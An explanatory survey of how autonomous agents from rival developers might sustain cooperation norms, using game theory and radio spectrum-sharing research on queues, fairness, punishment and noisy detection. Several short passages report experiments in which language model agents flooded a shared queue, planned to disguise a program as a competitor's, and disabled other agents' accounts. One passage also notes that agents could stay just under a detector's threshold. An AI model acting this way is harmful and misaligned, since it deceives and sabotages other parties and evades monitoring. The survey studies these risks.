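# Cooperation norms for autonomous agents built by rival developers

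## The problem and the ideas needed to follow it

An autonomous agent is a program or device that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Examples include large language models that run code or place orders through software tools, and radios that choose their own frequency. Agents from different companies increasingly share servers, job queues, network links and radio bands. These companies are rival developers, meaning that they compete, build their agents separately, and have not jointly designed how the agents will treat one another. A cooperation norm is a standard of conduct that such agents expect of one another and may enforce, such as waiting a minute before asking a busy server again. Researchers study when such conduct is stable and fair, and which rules, message formats and incentives bring it about.

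### Two agents and one queue

Suppose two agents, A and B, belong to different companies and submit jobs to the same computing queue. Each can request a slot slowly, say once a minute, or rapidly, many times a second. Rapid requests get an agent more of the free slots. But the queue must process every request it rejects, so the more requests the agents make, the fewer jobs it finishes. The table gives invented figures for jobs finished per hour, with A's first.

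| | B asks slowly | B asks rapidly |
|---|---|---|
| A asks slowly | 10, 10 | 2, 14 |
| A asks rapidly | 14, 2 | 4, 4 |

The queue is a contested resource, meaning a limited one that several agents use at once, so each agent's use leaves less for the others. A finishes more jobs by asking rapidly, whether B asks slowly (14 instead of 10) or rapidly (4 instead of 2). The same is true for B, so both ask rapidly and finish 4 jobs each, although they would have finished 10 each if both had asked slowly. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that language model agents flooded an experimental job queue in much this way.

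Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, after a later story about two suspects and their prison sentences. The outcome in which both agents ask rapidly is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies where no agent can gain by changing only its own. Both agents would be better off if both asked slowly, but that is not an equilibrium, because either one could raise its payoff from 10 to 14 by defecting and asking rapidly.

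That holds for a single hour. If the agents face each other hour after hour, they are in a repeated game and can later reward or punish each other for what they do now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the dilemma, had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950, and that the two often cooperated.

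The discount factor, written δ, is the weight an agent gives to future payoffs, and it lies between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.9, a job finished next hour counts as 0.9 of a job now, and a job in two hours as 0.81. The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the two agents will meet again. Suppose each agent follows a harsh rule, which is to ask slowly until the other asks rapidly, and then to ask rapidly for good. Keeping to the rule is worth 10 + 10δ + 10δ² and so on, which sums to 10/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 14 once and 4 in every later hour, or 14 + 4δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good when δ is 0.4 or more. Above that level the rule is self-enforcing, meaning that each agent does best to follow it as long as the other does, without anyone policing them.

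The result needs conditions that rival developers may not meet. Each agent must be able to see what the other did, and there must be no known last hour. In a known last hour, neither agent would have anything to lose by asking rapidly, which removes the reason for restraint in the hour before, and so on back to the start. Repetition can also make many different arrangements stable, including unfair ones. It is still an equilibrium for both agents to ask rapidly forever. If the agents weigh the future heavily enough, another equilibrium is a lopsided deal in which B may ask rapidly one hour in four while A stays slow. A then averages 8 jobs an hour and B averages 11, and A accepts this because the alternative is 4.

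### Coordination and cooperation

In a second version of the example, both companies are content to take turns, with one agent submitting in even minutes and the other in odd ones. One company's agent assumes that whichever agent registered first gets the even minutes, while the other company's agent assumes that whichever registered last gets them. If the first company's agent registered first, both agents submit in every even minute and collide, and the odd minutes go unused. This happens because the agents lack a common rule, even though neither is greedy. Either rule would work if both agents followed it.

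This is a coordination problem, because the agents want to follow the same rule but do not know which one. The philosopher David Lewis described its simplest form in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) restates it. Two players each pick one of two options, and each receives 1 if the picks match and 0 if they do not. Two drivers choosing a side of the road face this problem. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, as is both driving on the right, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

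Rapid asking is a cooperation problem, in which each agent gains by breaking a rule that helps all. In a coordination problem, agents want the same outcome, and communication can solve most of it. One agent announces what it will do and the others follow, since, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out, the leader has no incentive to lie and the followers have none to deviate. An announcement does little in the queue game, because an agent that has promised to ask slowly still finishes more jobs that hour by asking rapidly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* expects coordination failures to recede as AI systems become better at communicating and reasoning about others, while conflicts of interest could produce worse outcomes as capabilities grow. Giving every agent the same learning algorithm or altering the agents' objectives would suit a single designer, but the paper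 doubts both remedies where private, self-interested companies build the agents independently.

Most real cases mix the two. When several arrangements are self-enforcing, the agents still have to settle on one, and they will rarely prefer the same one.

### Three meanings of a fair share

If several agents compete for one bottleneck and each wants as much as it can get, the usual definitions of fairness all give every agent the same share (Le Boudec, 2021, *Rate adaptation, Congestion Control and Fairness*). The definitions differ once agents need different resources. Suppose computer cluster 1 can handle 16 jobs an hour and cluster 2 can handle 10. Agent B uses only cluster 1 and agent C only cluster 2, but each of agent A's jobs has to pass through both. So A and B together can run at most 16 jobs an hour, and A and C together at most 10.

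| Standard | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Best for the worst-off (max-min) | 5 | 11 | 5 | 21 |
| Proportional fairness | 4 | 12 | 6 | 22 |
| Largest total, for comparison | 0 | 16 | 10 | 26 |

The equal shares rule gives every agent the same amount and makes that amount as large as possible. Cluster 2 limits A and C to 5 each, so B also gets 5, and capacity for 6 jobs an hour goes unused in cluster 1. An allocation is Pareto-efficient if no agent can get more without another getting less. This one is not, because B could get more without taking anything from A or C.

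Max-min fairness removes the waste and still gives priority to the worst-off. In Le Boudec's definition, an allocation is max-min fair if raising any agent's rate would require lowering the rate of another agent whose rate is already no higher. Raising all rates together from zero produces this allocation. When the rates reach 5, cluster 2 is full, which fixes the rates of A and C. B's rate keeps rising until it reaches 11, when cluster 1 is full.

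Proportional fairness counts gains and losses as fractions of what each agent has. An allocation is proportionally fair if those fractions sum to zero or less for every feasible change. Le Boudec proves that exactly one allocation meets this condition, the one that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the rates, or equivalently their product. If A runs x jobs, B can run 16 − x and C can run 10 − x. The product x(16 − x)(10 − x) is largest where 1/x = 1/(16 − x) + 1/(10 − x), which gives x = 4. The product is then 288, compared with 275 under max-min fairness and 125 under equal shares. A gets less because each of its jobs occupies both clusters.

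A's owner will naturally argue for max-min fairness, and the owners of B and C will argue for proportional fairness. All three can do so in good faith, so calling a sharing rule fair means little without naming the standard of fairness.

### The minimum about radio

Radio engineers have worked on these problems for decades. A radio sends its signal over a range of frequencies, called a band, which is often divided into narrower channels. When two transmitters use the same frequencies at the same time, a receiver within reach of both may be unable to separate the signals. This interference depends on power, distance and obstacles. On that basis, Kurien (2018), in *DARPA SC2 Spectrum Collaboration Challenge*, a seminar at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, distinguished isolated radio networks, which benefit from using frequencies greedily, from crowded ones, which have to coordinate. Like isolated networks,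 a queue with spare capacity poses no dilemma.

Regulators have kept most of the desirable frequencies free of interference by licensing them, which gives one holder exclusive use. As a result, according to the Carnegie Mellon engineer Peha in *Sharing Spectrum through Spectrum Policy Reform and Cognitive Radio*, most of this spectrum sits idle wherever and whenever the holder is not transmitting. In an unlicensed band, such as those used by Wi-Fi and cordless phones, any approved device may transmit without an individual licence, but it has no protection from interference. Nobody limits how many devices operate in one place, but regulators typically cap their power.

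A cognitive radio senses its surroundings and chooses its own frequency, power and timing. It can transmit in the gaps of a licensed band, provided it protects the incumbent, the existing user that newcomers must give way to. It can also look for the quietest part of an unlicensed band.

The simplest norm for radios sharing a channel is to listen before talking, which means that a device transmits only after checking that the channel is silent. This check can fail. A hill may keep two transmitters from detecting each other even though a receiver between them picks up both. Also, if two devices are waiting for the same transmission to end, they will detect silence at the same moment and start together, and their transmissions will collide.

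Random back-off deals with that collision. Each device draws a random number of short time slots to wait, and the one with the lower number goes first. If both draw from eight slots, they tie one time in eight. Wi-Fi devices double the range after a failed attempt, which cuts the chance of another tie to one in sixteen. The procedure solves a coordination problem without any messages, but it is open to cheating. A device that always takes the first slot goes ahead of a neighbour that draws at random seven times in eight. Two devices that both do this collide every time, so their makers face the same problem as the two companies at the queue.

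### What rival developers may still share

Companies that do not design their agents together may have nothing in common. Peha uses the term "coexistence" for sharing without messages, where devices sense one another at most as interference. Any restraint the devices show has to come from their makers' interests or from outside.

They may instead share a fixed rule. In radio, such a rule is called an etiquette and is built into the device. One example is listening before talking. In a more elaborate example from Peha, a device that has transmitted for a long time or at high power must find the channel idle for a fairly long period before it may transmit again. This kind of etiquette leaves engineers free to choose a device's design but changes which designs are advantageous.

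A message channel lets separately built agents tell one another things that no sensor could pick up. It requires a protocol, which is a shared format and procedure for exchanging messages or taking turns. Kurien calls the aim "coordination without co-design". Peha lists considerable drawbacks: more complex devices, delay, extra traffic, a uniformity that can hold back innovation, and security problems when systems with no reason to trust one another have to cooperate. A channel also doesn't change anyone's incentives, and an agent can use it to mislead.

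A common score does change them. If each agent's reward depends partly on how the worst-served agent fares, an agent that takes too much reduces its own reward. The US defence research agency DARPA built the Spectrum Collaboration Challenge (SC2, 2016 to 2019), a contest for rival teams' radios, around a score of this sort.

The last possibility is a referee, an outside party that allocates the resource or punishes violations. A referee can be a regulator or, in Peha's account, a band manager, which is a company that holds the licence to a frequency band it has no use for itself and rents it out for months or milliseconds. Referees need infrastructure and authority. A working system may combine a referee with a rule, a channel or a score.

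### Why compare AI agents with radios

The commercial position is much the same. Competing manufacturers sell devices that act on their own, in numbers nobody controls, and each can improve its product in ways that harm strangers. Peha thinks that engineers who must choose between improving their own device's performance and reducing interference with a stranger's will naturally tend to favour their own.

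Experience with radio also suggests that how well sharing works depends heavily on who is sharing. US public safety agencies pool channels with relatively few complaints about hogging. Peha's explanation is that the same small group interacts repeatedly and its members have an interest in each other's success. Competing mobile carriers would also gain a lot from pooling, but Peha expects that some would transmit needlessly just to deprive their rivals of spectrum. Companies that sell AI agents look more like the carriers than the public safety agencies.

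The comparison may not hold where language model agents can do things that radios do only crudely or not at all. These agents can talk about anything in ordinary language, so they might negotiate a rule that no designer foresaw. They might also agree on a rule that benefits them and harms everybody else.

Autonomous agents can devise their own deceptions. A radio may also benefit from falsely reporting that the incumbent is active, but someone has to program it to do so beforehand. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent planned to disguise its program as a competitor's.

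Agents can also copy themselves. Under a rule of equal shares per agent, a company that runs nine copies against a rival's one takes nine-tenths of the queue. Copying also weakens punishment, because an agent with a bad record can return as a fresh copy without that record.

Finally, agents can tamper with one another. A radio can jam its neighbour but cannot ordinarily rewrite the neighbour's software. Agents with access to the same machine can come close to that. In Anthropic's trials, some disabled the others' accounts and killed their running programs. Those agents were all Claude models, so the trials leave open how rival developers' agents would behave. But the possibility of tampering weakens the repeated-game argument that A will ask slowly because B would otherwise retaliate permanently, since A has no retaliation to fear if it can shut B down.

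## Game theory: when self-interested radios share a band fairly

The queue example used invented payoffs, but radio engineers can calculate real ones because physics sets how much data each system can send under any division of a band. Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, used such calculations to determine which sharing rules would last if every system served only itself and no authority checked compliance.

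### Rates and interference

In their model a system is one transmitter and one receiver. It has a fixed amount of power and chooses how to distribute it, either thinly over the whole band or more densely over a part. The receiver treats the other systems' signals as noise. System i then gets the data rate

Rᵢ = ∫₀ᵂ log₂( 1 + cᵢᵢ pᵢ(f) / ( N₀ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cⱼᵢ pⱼ(f) ) ) df

Here W is the width of the band, N₀ is the background noise, and pᵢ(f) is the power that system i uses at frequency f. The gain cⱼᵢ measures how strongly system j's signal arrives at system i's receiver, so cᵢᵢ applies to the wanted signal and the other gains, called cross-gains, apply to interference. The integral adds up the rate over all frequencies. Because of the logarithm, each increase in power at one frequency raises the rate by less than the one before, which gives each system a reason to use more of the band. But its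 power also appears in the denominator of every other system's rate.

A system's best reply to a given pattern of interference is called water-filling. It puts more power where noise and interference are low, just as water poured into a container with an uneven floor is deepest where the floor is low. If all the others spread their power evenly, the floor is flat and the best reply is to spread evenly too. Everyone spreading power evenly across the whole band is therefore always an equilibrium of a single round. Etkin and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium if, at every receiver, the cross-gains add up to less than the gain of the wanted signal.

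### Two systems, worked through

Two systems, A and B, share a band of width 1. Each has power 100, the noise is 1 and each wanted signal has gain 1, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 100. The cross-gain is 0.25 in both directions. Rates are in bits per second per hertz of the band.

Suppose first that the radios split the band. Each concentrates its power in half the width. This doubles its power density to 200 and avoids interference, so each gets ½ log₂(1 + 200) = 3.83.

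If both spread over the whole band, each has density 100 everywhere and receives interference of 0.25 × 100 = 25 on top of the noise, so each gets log₂(1 + 100/26) = 2.28.

Suppose A keeps to its half and B does not. For B, noise plus interference is 1 in its own half and 1 + 0.25 × 200 = 51 in A's half. Water-filling brings both halves to the same level, so B transmits at density 125 in its own half and 75 in A's, since 1 + 125 = 51 + 75. These densities average 100, which uses exactly B's available power. B's rate is ½ log₂(1 + 125) + ½ log₂(1 + 75/51) = 3.49 + 0.65 = 4.14. A receives interference of 0.25 × 75 = 18.75, so its rate is ½ log₂(1 + 200/19.75) = 1.74.

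B gains about 0.3 and A loses about 2.1. A will not accept this, and if each keeps giving its best reply, both end up spreading over the whole band at 2.28. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and more power makes it worse. As Etkin and colleagues show, the rate from spreading at this cross-gain can never exceed log₂ 5, or 2.32, however strong the transmitters, while the rate from splitting grows without limit.

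### How the threat works

Neighbouring radio systems often coexist for a long time, so the same game repeats. Etkin and colleagues give each system a trigger strategy, the same harsh rule as in the queue example: after any breach of the split, everyone spreads over the whole band for good. Keeping to the split is then worth 3.83/(1 − δ) and cheating 4.14 + 2.28δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by 1 − δ, the split holds if

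3.83 ≥ 4.14(1 − δ) + 2.28δ, which means δ ≥ (4.14 − 3.83)/(4.14 − 2.28) ≈ 0.17.

The threat is believable because spreading is the best reply to spreading. Once A expects B to spread, A loses nothing by carrying out the punishment.

The punishment also doesn't have to last forever. B loses 3.83 − 2.28 = 1.55 in each round of punishment, about five times what it gained by cheating. A single round of spreading, followed by a return to the split, deters B if δ is at least about 0.2.

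Etkin and colleagues prove more generally that sufficiently patient systems can sustain any achievable set of rates that gives each system more than it would get if all of them spread their power evenly across the band. They also prove that a system can secure this all-spread rate by spreading its own power evenly, whatever the others do, so no equilibrium, repeated or not, can give it less. The all-spread rates are therefore the minimum under any possible norm, and much of what follows depends on how high they are.

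### Stronger interference makes sharing easier

Repeating the calculation while changing only the cross-gain gives the following rates for each system. The last column is the discount factor above which permanent punishment sustains the split.

| Cross-gain | Both spread | Both split | Lone deviator | δ needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.14 | 3.83 | 5.00 | no reason to split |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 3.83 | 4.60 | 0.61 |
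| 0.25 | 2.28 | 3.83 | 4.14 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 1.57 | 3.83 | 3.91 | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.83 | 3.83 | 0 |

Below a cross-gain of about 0.07, the systems barely interfere with each other and both do better by spreading across the band, so a norm against spreading would only do harm. Above that level the dilemma appears. Cheating is hardest to deter where interference is mild, because a system gains a lot by cheating and loses little when the other retaliates.

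At a cross-gain of 1 the dilemma disappears. B now faces a floor of 1 + 200 = 201 in A's half. Putting all its power into its own half raises the level there to 201 as well, so B gains nothing by moving any of it. The split is therefore an equilibrium even if the systems meet only once. Both spreading is still an equilibrium, at 0.99 each, so the systems have a coordination problem. They need to agree on who gets which half, but the agreement doesn't need to be enforced.

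Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, describe a similar sequence for two systems that can only split or water-fill. They call the game "deadlock" when interference is weak, the prisoner's dilemma when it is stronger, and "chicken" when it is stronger still. In chicken, a system does better being exploited than fighting back. This game arises because the systems are limited to two options. If they can divide their power as they like, fighting back remains worthwhile up to a cross-gain of 1.

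Whether the split is stable also depends on how regulators limit power. In the model of Etkin and colleagues, any power that B sends into A's half has to come out of its own half. In unlicensed bands, regulators usually cap the power at each frequency instead. *Sharing of Unlicensed Spectrum by Strategic Operators* (Teng, Guo and Honig, 2014) assumes this kind of cap, which lets B transmit in A's half without reducing power in its own. Suppose the cap allows a density of 200 everywhere and the cross-gain is 1. B keeps the 3.83 from its own half and adds ½ log₂(1 + 200/201) = 0.50 from A's, while A drops to 0.50. If both do this, each gets 1.00. The split was self-enforcing under a limit on total power, but now it needs a threat of retaliation, with δ of at least about 0.15.

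Better equipment can change which sharing arrangement is worth protecting. *5 Shades of Cooperation* (2026) simulated operators whose antennas can steer signals away from one another's users. When the operators cooperated in sharing the same frequencies, the median user got more than 2.5 times the data rate they got when operators split the band or used it without coordination. Limited coordination was enough for most of that gain, but the operators still had to exchange some information.

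### Unequal systems

Etkin and colleagues also place a strong system with power 10, such as a Wi-Fi network, beside a weak one with power 1, such as a Bluetooth device. In one layout, each transmitter reaches the other system's receiver with a gain of 1.1. In another, the weak transmitter is close to the strong system's receiver and reaches it with a gain of 10, while the strong transmitter reaches the weak system's receiver with a gain of 0.5.

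In both layouts the product of the cross-gains exceeds the product of the wanted gains. Etkin and colleagues prove that every efficient allocation then keeps the two systems on separate frequencies, where cross-gains no longer matter. So the efficient options are identical in the two layouts, and only the all-spread floor differs. Their parameters give these rates:

| | Strong system | Weak system |
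|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 3.26 | 0.33 |
| Proportional fairness | 2.51 | 0.72 |
| Max-min fairness | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both spread, equal cross-gains | 2.53 | 0.12 |
| Both spread, weak transmitter close by | 0.93 | 0.22 |

With equal cross-gains, the strong system gets 2.53 without any agreement. It will never accept max-min fairness, which would leave it with 0.95, and it narrowly refuses proportional fairness, under which the weak system can get at most 0.71 instead of 0.72. When the weak transmitter is close by, the strong system gets only 0.93 without an agreement, and all three divisions become sustainable, even the equal one. The weak system has no more need for the band and no more power than before, but it can now do more damage to the strong system.

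The loss from self-interest depends on the case. Etkin and colleagues gave two systems equal power, varied the cross-gains between 0 and 1, and compared the proportionally fair rates with the best rates that self-interested systems could sustain. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1, no system lost more than about 5%, since noise mattered more than interference. At a ratio of 10, the loss reached 50%, but only in very lopsided layouts. Over most of the range there was no loss, which made the authors optimistic. The lopsided cases may matter most for rival developers, because a developer whose agents are barely harmed by others' selfish behavior has no reason to accept a fair rule.

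### Lending spectrum when traffic varies

Etkin and colleagues assume that systems always have data to send. Teng and colleagues instead studied mobile operators with intermittent traffic, at a time when the industry was considering whether to run LTE, the fourth-generation mobile standard, in unlicensed bands.

Their simplest scheme gives each operator a fixed, equal part of the band. If any operator deviates, all of them transmit at full power across the whole band for T time slots, then return to their own parts. T has to be long enough that an operator's total loss over those slots exceeds the most it could gain by deviating once. The temporary punishment still deters cheating but lets the operators recover from a mistake.

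Fixed parts waste spectrum whenever one operator is busy and another is not. In the second scheme, operators report at the start of each slot whether their traffic is high or low, and one with low traffic lends some spectrum to one with high traffic. No money changes hands, but each operator has a running balance of what it has lent and borrowed, with limits on both debt and credit. Lending makes sense because spectrum is worth much more to an operator in a busy hour than in a quiet one. For the same reason, an operator that falsely claims to be busy uses up credit that it would value more later. Teng and colleagues prove that honest reporting and lending form an equilibrium if the loans and the punishment are of suitable size and the operators are patient enough.

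Guo, Teng and Honig (2014), in *LTE in Unlicensed Spectrum*, a conference talk, give an example that can be checked by hand. Two operators are each busy half the time, independently of each other. A clear channel carries 8 bits/s/Hz and a fully contested one carries 1, and traffic in quiet periods is worth almost nothing. For a band of width W, an operator's average value is:

- W/2 if both use everything, because it is busy half the time and then gets 1 bit/s/Hz over the whole band;
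- 2W with fixed halves, because it is busy half the time and then gets 8 bits/s/Hz over half the band;
- 3W with lending, because a quarter of the time it alone is busy and has the whole band (8W), and another quarter of the time both are busy and it has half (4W).

In this example, giving each operator a separate part of the band brings a fourfold gain, and lending spectrum adds another 50%. In simulations by Teng and colleagues, lending added only 16% at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000. Spectrum in those simulations was still worth a fifth as much to a quiet operator as to a busy one, so lenders gave up more with each loan than in this example. In both cases, most of the benefit comes from dividing the band.

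### Restraint without a threat

All these schemes rely on punishment. Grokop and Tse (2008), in *Spectrum Sharing between Wireless Networks*, found conditions in which rivals limit their transmissions without it. Their players are whole networks, each with many links scattered over the same area. Each network chooses the probability that each of its links transmits in a given time slot, aiming to maximize its own average throughput. Transmitting more often gives a network more chances to send data but also increases interference among its own links.

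The outcome depends on how quickly signals fade. Received power falls with distance raised to the power α, which is 2 in empty space and usually higher among buildings. Let Λ₁ and Λ₂ be the average numbers of simultaneous transmissions that each network has within the range of one link. When both are large, network 1's throughput is proportional to

Λ₁ / (Λ₁ + Λ₂)^(α/2).

Suppose the two networks are equally active and network 1 makes 1% more transmission attempts. Total attempts rise by 0.5%, which lowers the data delivered per attempt by α/2 times that, or α/4 percent. Network 1 therefore delivers more data if α is below 4 and less if α is above 4.

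With α below 4, each network keeps raising its activity above the other's until the sparser one has all its links transmitting at once. The denser one stops at 2/(α − 2) times that level, if it has enough links to reach it. The loss compared with cooperation grows without limit as the networks become denser. With α above 4, each network does better by being slightly less active than its rival. If both are dense enough, they settle at the same moderate level, and the loss doesn't depend on the number of links.

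Grokop and Tse checked this by simulating 400 transmitters of one network and 200 of the other. Each network repeatedly adjusted its transmission probability in whichever direction raised its own throughput. At α = 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, the results matched the theory. When the devices instead checked whether they would disturb others before transmitting, the networks were already nearly cooperative at α = 3.5.

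Grokop and Tse attribute this restraint to cooperation inside each network, which means a network bears part of the congestion it causes. A company with a thousand agents on one server has a similar reason to hold back, because its agents interfere with each other, but a company with a single agent there does not. Even for the large company, this incentive is strong enough only if crowding badly degrades each request.

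### What the results assume

The folk theorem, economists' name for the general result about patience and punishment, requires players who keep interacting. Teng and colleagues consider a discount factor very close to 1 realistic for mobile operators, because a slot lasts seconds or minutes and operators care about revenue over days at least. Base stations also stay in place, unlike a visitor's phone or an agent with one errand.

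Etkin and colleagues also assume that each system can see what the others did, but Teng and colleagues think the exact distribution of a rival's power is hard to measure. Teng and colleagues prefer to give each system a separate part of the band, partly because it is easier to check whether a system is transmitting outside its own part. *Can Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Protect Passive Radio Sciences?* (2026) multiplies the expected punishment by the chance of detecting a violation, so poor detection weakens even a harsh penalty.

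Calculating the fair split requires knowing every system's power and gains. *Competitive Spectrum Management with Incomplete Information* (2010) notes that exchanging these figures can take a lot of capacity when conditions change quickly, and that a system may benefit from misreporting its own. On the economic side, most research on spectrum sharing has also assumed complete information, with rational firms that know market demand fully, according to *Learning Market Competition in Shared Spectrum* (2026).

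This assumption may be less of an obstacle for AI agents than it looks. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that independently deployed agents come close to an equilibrium of a repeated game even if they have to learn their own payoffs from noisy experience. The proof requires that agents see every action, update their beliefs about the others from what they observe, and start with beliefs that don't rule out what the others actually do. But the theorem doesn't establish which equilibrium they approach, and spreading over the whole band forever is one of the possible equilibria. Kang's simulations used copies of a single model, Qwen 3.5-27B, playing each other, which is a much easier setting than one with agents from rival developers.

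If the worked example had ten systems instead of two, the required discount factor would rise from 0.17 to about 0.28, which is still modest. The bigger problem is that a single deviation or false alarm would make all ten spread their power across the whole band.

Newcomers also make sharing harder to sustain. Teng and colleagues model operators that decide whether to pay a fixed cost to enter, knowing that those already present will transmit everywhere if there are too many. In their numerical example, an entry cost of 10 admits 7 operators and a cost of 1 admits 72. At zero cost, the number has no limit and everyone's revenue falls to zero. Building a mobile network is expensive, but starting another copy of a software agent costs almost nothing.

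Finally, the players have to agree on one of infinitely many equilibria. The radio papers mostly leave this choice to others. Etkin and colleagues suggest a widely known standard or a mandate from the US regulator, the Federal Communications Commission. Teng and colleagues expect operators to negotiate in standards bodies, and in their talk they recommend that the standard include a mechanism for punishing violators. Agents that meet without a standard would need another way to settle on the same convention.

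Leshem and Zehavi discuss the Nash bargaining solution, a formula that could replace haggling. It selects the division that maximizes the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement. John Nash showed that it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: it wastes nothing, treats identical players identically, does not depend on the units of measurement, and gives the same result when unchosen options are removed. If players would get nothing without an agreement, it is the same as proportional fairness.

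For the strong and weak systems above, with the all-spread rates as the fallback, the formula gives the weak one about 0.47 when the cross-gains are equal and 0.70 when its transmitter is close to the strong system's receiver. The formula settles the dispute, but it gives a system more when that system can do more harm to the other. Leshem and Zehavi themselves warn that Nash's conditions may be unacceptable in some situations.

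### Agents that are short-lived or easily replaced

Since δ can stand for the chance of meeting again, cooperation in the worked example requires only about a 17% chance of another round, or 61% if the cross-gain is 0.1. An agent that uses a resource once and leaves has a discount factor of zero, so the theory predicts that it will play the one-shot equilibrium. In the first model, such agents spread over the whole band when the cross-gain is below 1. When it is 1 or more, they can keep to a split, provided they know which half is whose.

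If a developer sends a series of short-lived agents to the same server and collects the payoff from each, the developer is the long-lived player. Its agents can sustain a norm if it has built them to protect its future access as well as finish the current job. Replacing an agent lets the developer escape a ban on that agent, but not a punishment that congests the server for everyone, because the replacement suffers from it too. The developer can escape both punishments by moving to a different server.

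Language models follow this logic only in part. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) had models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and raised the chance that each round would be the last. When that chance was 75%, Google's Gemini always defected, as the theory predicts, while OpenAI's model always cooperated. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) found that most models cooperated more as the discount factor rose, especially those trained to reason at length. But in *CoopEval* (2026), giving agents access to one another's record worked better when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Some models, including GPT-5.2, also often defected in the first round of certain games, even though they knew the game would repeat. Even if a developer calculates that a norm is self-enforcing among patient, rational agents, it still has to test whether actual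 agents behave that way.

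## Game theory: hidden actions and false reports

The threats in the previous section work because every system can see what the others did and knows how much interference they suffer. Agents from rival developers will often know neither. An agent on a slow server can't easily tell whether a competitor is flooding the queue or the server is just busy, and it has to rely on the competitor's own reports of how urgent its jobs are. Economists call the first problem hidden action and the second hidden information.

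### A noisy detector

In the earlier example of systems A and B, with a cross-gain of 0.25, each gets 3.83 if they split the band and 2.28 if both spread over it. If only one spreads, it gets 4.14. Suppose they now rely on a shared detector that sounds an alarm to both when it registers power in the wrong half. Noise sets it off in 5% of the rounds in which both systems keep to their own halves.

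If an alarm triggers permanent punishment, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average (1/0.05) and ends within 14 rounds half the time. It never resumes, even though nobody cheated. If an alarm triggers only L rounds of spreading, cooperation resumes afterwards and takes up 20/(20 + L) of all rounds in the long run.

| Rounds of punishment after an alarm | Share of rounds spent cooperating | Average rate |
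|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 3.75 |
| 5 | 80% | 3.52 |
| 20 | 50% | 3.05 |
| Permanent | 0% in the long run | 2.28 |

The punishment still has to deter, and the detector will also miss some real breaches. Let q be the chance that a breach sets off the alarm. Cheating raises the risk of punishment only from 0.05 to q, so for very patient systems the split holds if

(q − 0.05) × 1.55L / (1 + 0.05L) ≥ 0.31

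Here 0.31 is the gain from cheating once and 1.55 is the loss in each round of punishment. The division allows for the false alarms that would have interrupted cooperation anyway. One round of punishment is enough to deter cheating if the detector catches half of all breaches, and three rounds are enough if it catches 15%. If it catches fewer than about 6%, even permanent punishment is not enough.

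In *Repeated open spectrum sharing game with cheat-proof strategies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2009) used temporary punishment of this kind, which Wu's thesis calls "punish-and-forgive". The thesis also describes an optimal amount of time for a radio to spend listening for other signals. More listening reduces false alarms but also reduces the data the radio sends, because it cannot easily detect other signals while it is transmitting.

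The problem gets worse as the number of systems grows. If ten systems each run their own detector with a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one false alarm occurs in 40% of rounds. If any alarm triggers permanent punishment, cooperation ends after two or three rounds on average.

If the threat of punishment works, nobody cheats, so A and B both know that every alarm is false. They have to punish anyway, because if they ignored alarms, either could cheat without being punished. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in a cartel whose members face uncertain demand. A low price may result from a member secretly overselling or from weak demand, and the cartel has to respond with a price war in either case.

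### When only one side hears the alarm

The example assumed that both systems receive the same alarm. If only A receives it, B sees A spreading for no apparent reason and may retaliate. Under tit-for-tat, where each player copies the other's last move, one such mistake can lead the two to take turns retaliating indefinitely.

Hoang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks*, distinguish two kinds of mistake. In a perception error, a player misreads what another did. In an implementation error, a player means to cooperate but fails, as when a radio agrees to relay a neighbour's packets but loses them to a bad channel. One remedy they describe is generosity, or letting some apparent breaches pass. Another is contrition, in which a player that broke the rule by accident accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating. Contrition helps only an agent that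 knows it made a mistake, so it doesn't help one that is falsely accused.

Players can also wait for more evidence before punishing. In *Near-Optimal Deviation-Proof Medium Access Control Designs in Wireless Networks*, Phan, Park and van der Schaar (2010) had radios collect signals over many time slots, apply a statistical test and punish only if the test failed. Suppose ten radios share a channel and each transmits in a random tenth of the slots. The channel is then idle 35% of the time. A radio that secretly doubles its rate also doubles its successful transmissions, but idle time falls only to 31%. Chance alone moves the idle share by about 5 percentage points over 100 slots, which is enough to hide the cheating, but by only about half a point over 10,000 slots, which makes the cheating detectable.

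Phan and colleagues prove that such a protocol can come as close as one likes to the best cooperative result. If all radios observe the same signals, no cheating strategy gains more than a trivial amount. The guarantee is narrower if the signals differ between radios, because it then covers only cheats who transmit at a constant rate. This gap is serious for AI agents, which could vary their behaviour to stay just under the test's threshold.

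### Losing a turn instead of jamming the band

When everyone spreads as a punishment, the lost data benefits nobody. *Dynamic Spectrum Sharing Among Repeatedly Interacting Selfish Users With Imperfect Monitoring* (Xiao and van der Schaar, 2012) presents a penalty that avoids this waste.

Xiao and van der Schaar model several users sharing a radio band whose incumbent tolerates interference up to a fixed limit. A local server measures the total interference, with some error, and broadcasts a distress signal when the reading is above the limit. The signal doesn't identify which user caused the interference. They assume that the users interfere with one another so strongly that the efficient arrangement is to transmit one at a time, so each user transmits at its allowed power during its turn and at zero power otherwise.

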